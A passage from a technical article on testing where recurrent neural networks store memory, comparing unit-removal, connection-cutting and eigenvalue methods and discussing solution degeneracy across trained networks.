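| Network A | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.95, twice |
| Network B | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.95 and −0.95 |
| 20-unit chain | 0% | 0% | 0% for unit 20, 100% for any other | 0, twenty times |
| 20 uncoupled units | 100% | 95% | 95% | 0.95, twenty times |
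| 20 units coupled all to all | practically 0% | 36% | 95% | 0.95 once, 0 nineteen times |

Only the first test measures whether the units can keep the state without one another. It separates network A and the uncoupled units from the other three.

Removing a unit at the readout measures how much that unit contributes to the final output at that moment. Networks A and B give the same result because their activity is identical until then. Donnelly and Roegiest measured something close to this, although they also retrained the classifier.

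Removing a unit throughout the delay also removes any input the other units needed from it, but the size of the loss is still a poor guide to the mechanism. Network A and the uncoupled units both keep memory in single units. When one unit is removed, Network A keeps 50% of the signal because it has two units, while the uncoupled group keeps 95% because it has 20. Network A's result is closer to that of the all-to-all network, which keeps memory through its connections.

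The difference between the two kinds of removal is more informative. In network A and the uncoupled units, the damage is the same whenever the removal begins. In network B and the all-to-all network, early removal does more damage because other units depended on the missing one. But this doesn't show that the missing unit depended on them. In the 1,000-unit tanh network, unit 1 holds the bit by itself and all the others copy it. Removing unit 1 throughout the delay destroys the memory, while removing it at the readout reduces the signal by only a thousandth.

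The eigenvalues are a good guide to how long the memory lasts in every network here except the chain. All the others have an eigenvalue of 0.95, whether units or connections hold the state.

### Which conflicts are real

Two results conflict only if they can't both be true of the same network under the same conditions. Most of the disagreements so far don't meet this standard.

Many conflicting answers come from asking different questions. In the sentiment case, one study tested where a classifier can read the sentiment, and another tracked how the state moves as words arrive. Researchers may also be studying different memories in the same network. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) reports that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line for 5 to 10 steps, which changes how the network processes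 the words that follow. These movements did not appear at all in the two main patterns of activity. Two experimenters could therefore correctly report memories of very different lengths in the same GRU, one lasting a few words and the other hundreds.

Using different coordinates can also make compatible results look contradictory, as it did for network B. Comparing two studies requires checking that "unit" means the same thing in both, especially when one analyses channels and the other heads.

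Two experimenters who remove the same unit can also report very different losses if one removes it for the whole delay and the other only at the readout, as the table shows.

Redundancy is harder to detect because each test can give a correct but misleading result. Suppose a single bistable unit stores a bit, 20 coupled tanh units separately store the same bit, and the output is the sign of the sum of all 21 units. The network still gives the right answer if an experimenter either cuts the connections or removes the bistable unit, but it falls to chance if the experimenter does both. Each test alone therefore suggests that whatever was removed doesn't matter. Finding one set of units that matters also doesn't rule out another, as the nearly disjoint sets of important heads in Mamba-2 show.

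The sentiment case contains one real conflict. Radford and colleagues inferred that one unit held almost all the retained information about sentiment, because adding the other 4,095 units improved accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points. That measurement is still valid, but a small improvement can also mean that the other units contain much the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest showed that they do, which undermines the inference, by finding that a classifier without the sentiment unit was almost as accurate.

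### Different solutions to one task

Two networks can also give different results because they learned different solutions, which researchers call solution degeneracy. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024; NeurIPS 2025), Huang, Singh and colleagues measured it in 3,400 tanh networks trained on four tasks, including storing several bits and comparing two pulses separated by a delay. In each condition, they trained 50 networks from different starting weights until all reached a similar error.

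To compare the networks' activity, they fitted a linear rule to how each network's state changes over time and measured how far apart the rules were after rotating them to match as closely as possible. To compare weights, they measured the distance between connection matrices after renumbering the units to make the matrices match as closely as possible. To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the delay or the trial and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

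| Change | Activity | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

In feature learning, training reshapes a network's internal features, so the network doesn't just rely on the random ones it started with. Larger networks usually show less feature learning, so Huang and colleagues held its strength constant when they varied network size. Without this control, larger networks can become less alike in their activity.

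Lengthening the delay in the comparison task made the networks' activity more alike and their weights less alike, as did making a task harder in other ways. Because the cutting test depends on the weights, we can't assume that 50 networks with similar activity would all respond to a cut in the same way. Network B, for example, is an exact rotation of two uncoupled units that keep 0.95 and −0.95 of their own values. A comparison that ignores rotations should therefore treat the two networks as identical, yet R is 0 for one and 1 for the other. Comparing the weights would detect a difference, but it wouldn't show that the difference changes what holds the memory.

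Huang and colleagues left sorting their networks by mechanism to future work, so their results show how much the networks vary but not how many hold information in single units. In a later summary, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, harder tasks or regularization for finding common mechanisms, and smaller networks or weaker feature learning for studying individual differences. Following the first recommendation will produce more consistent results, but these may reflect the training conditions as much as the task.

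Even if every trained network solves a task the same way, the task may not require that solution. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 ordinary networks to add up one of two noisy signals, using ten sets of starting weights at each of four scales. All 40 stored the running total along lines of slow points. They then trained more networks with a penalty for activity that could linearly predict an earlier network's activity. These networks also learned the task, but kept the total in oscillating activity instead of slow points. In a task with three bits to store, the penalised networks again held the bits without relying on fixed points. Ordinary training may rarely find these alternative solutions.

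Ordinary training can also produce several solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* reports that networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, and that their activity on the trained inputs partly predicted which kind each had learned. Yamaguti and Nakamura recommend checking any proposed mechanism across several runs because, in their rhythm-generating networks, the units behind the theta rhythm formed a largely independent group in most runs, while other parts of the structure varied. The agreement that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found across architectures is encouraging, but they analysed only the best network for each combination of architecture and dataset, so it gives little evidence of how much networks of the same kind vary.

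### An order for the tests

The tests work best if the experimenter starts with easy ones that rule out explanations and leaves those with ambiguous results until there are other results to compare them with. Before starting, the experimenter has to choose what counts as a unit, how long the delay is, which pair of trials to use and how much signal must remain.

1. Calculate how much each unit could keep alone over the whole delay, from its leak, its self-connection or the product of its recorded gate values. If the answer is practically nothing for every unit, the units can't hold the state unaided. This was the case in the networks that Kurtkaya and colleagues trained, apart from any help from self-connections.
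2. Cut the influences between units, starting at several different steps. If the memory disappears, repeat the cut with each influence replaced by its average across the two trials. In a gated network, do this both with the gates frozen and with the gates recomputed.
3. Remove units and groups of units, first at the readout only and then throughout the delay, with random groups of the same size for comparison.
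4. If the memory survives both the cut and the removals, combine them to look for redundant mechanisms.
5. Use eigenvalues or slow points to predict how long the memory will last, then check the prediction by extending the delay. If the update matrix changes with the input, multiply the matrices for the actual sequence. The extended delay can reveal differences that the trained one hides. In their model of mouse cortex, Qian and Pehlevan found that only networks trained with noise kept a stable choice when the go signal came late or not at all.
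6. Repeat the decisive tests on networks trained from different starting weights, and count how many give each result.

If the results still disagree, the experimenter should report them all, with the conditions that produced each one, instead of choosing a single label. For the all-to-all network, the experimenter would report that almost nothing survives 19 steps without the connections, that removing one unit causes a loss of 5% at the readout and 64% over the whole delay, and that the only slow mode has an eigenvalue of 0.95. For the byte-level sentiment network, the experimenter would report that one unit is nearly enough to read the sentiment at the end of a review, that the other units are enough without it, and that neither study tested whether that unit or the others keep the sentiment while the network reads.
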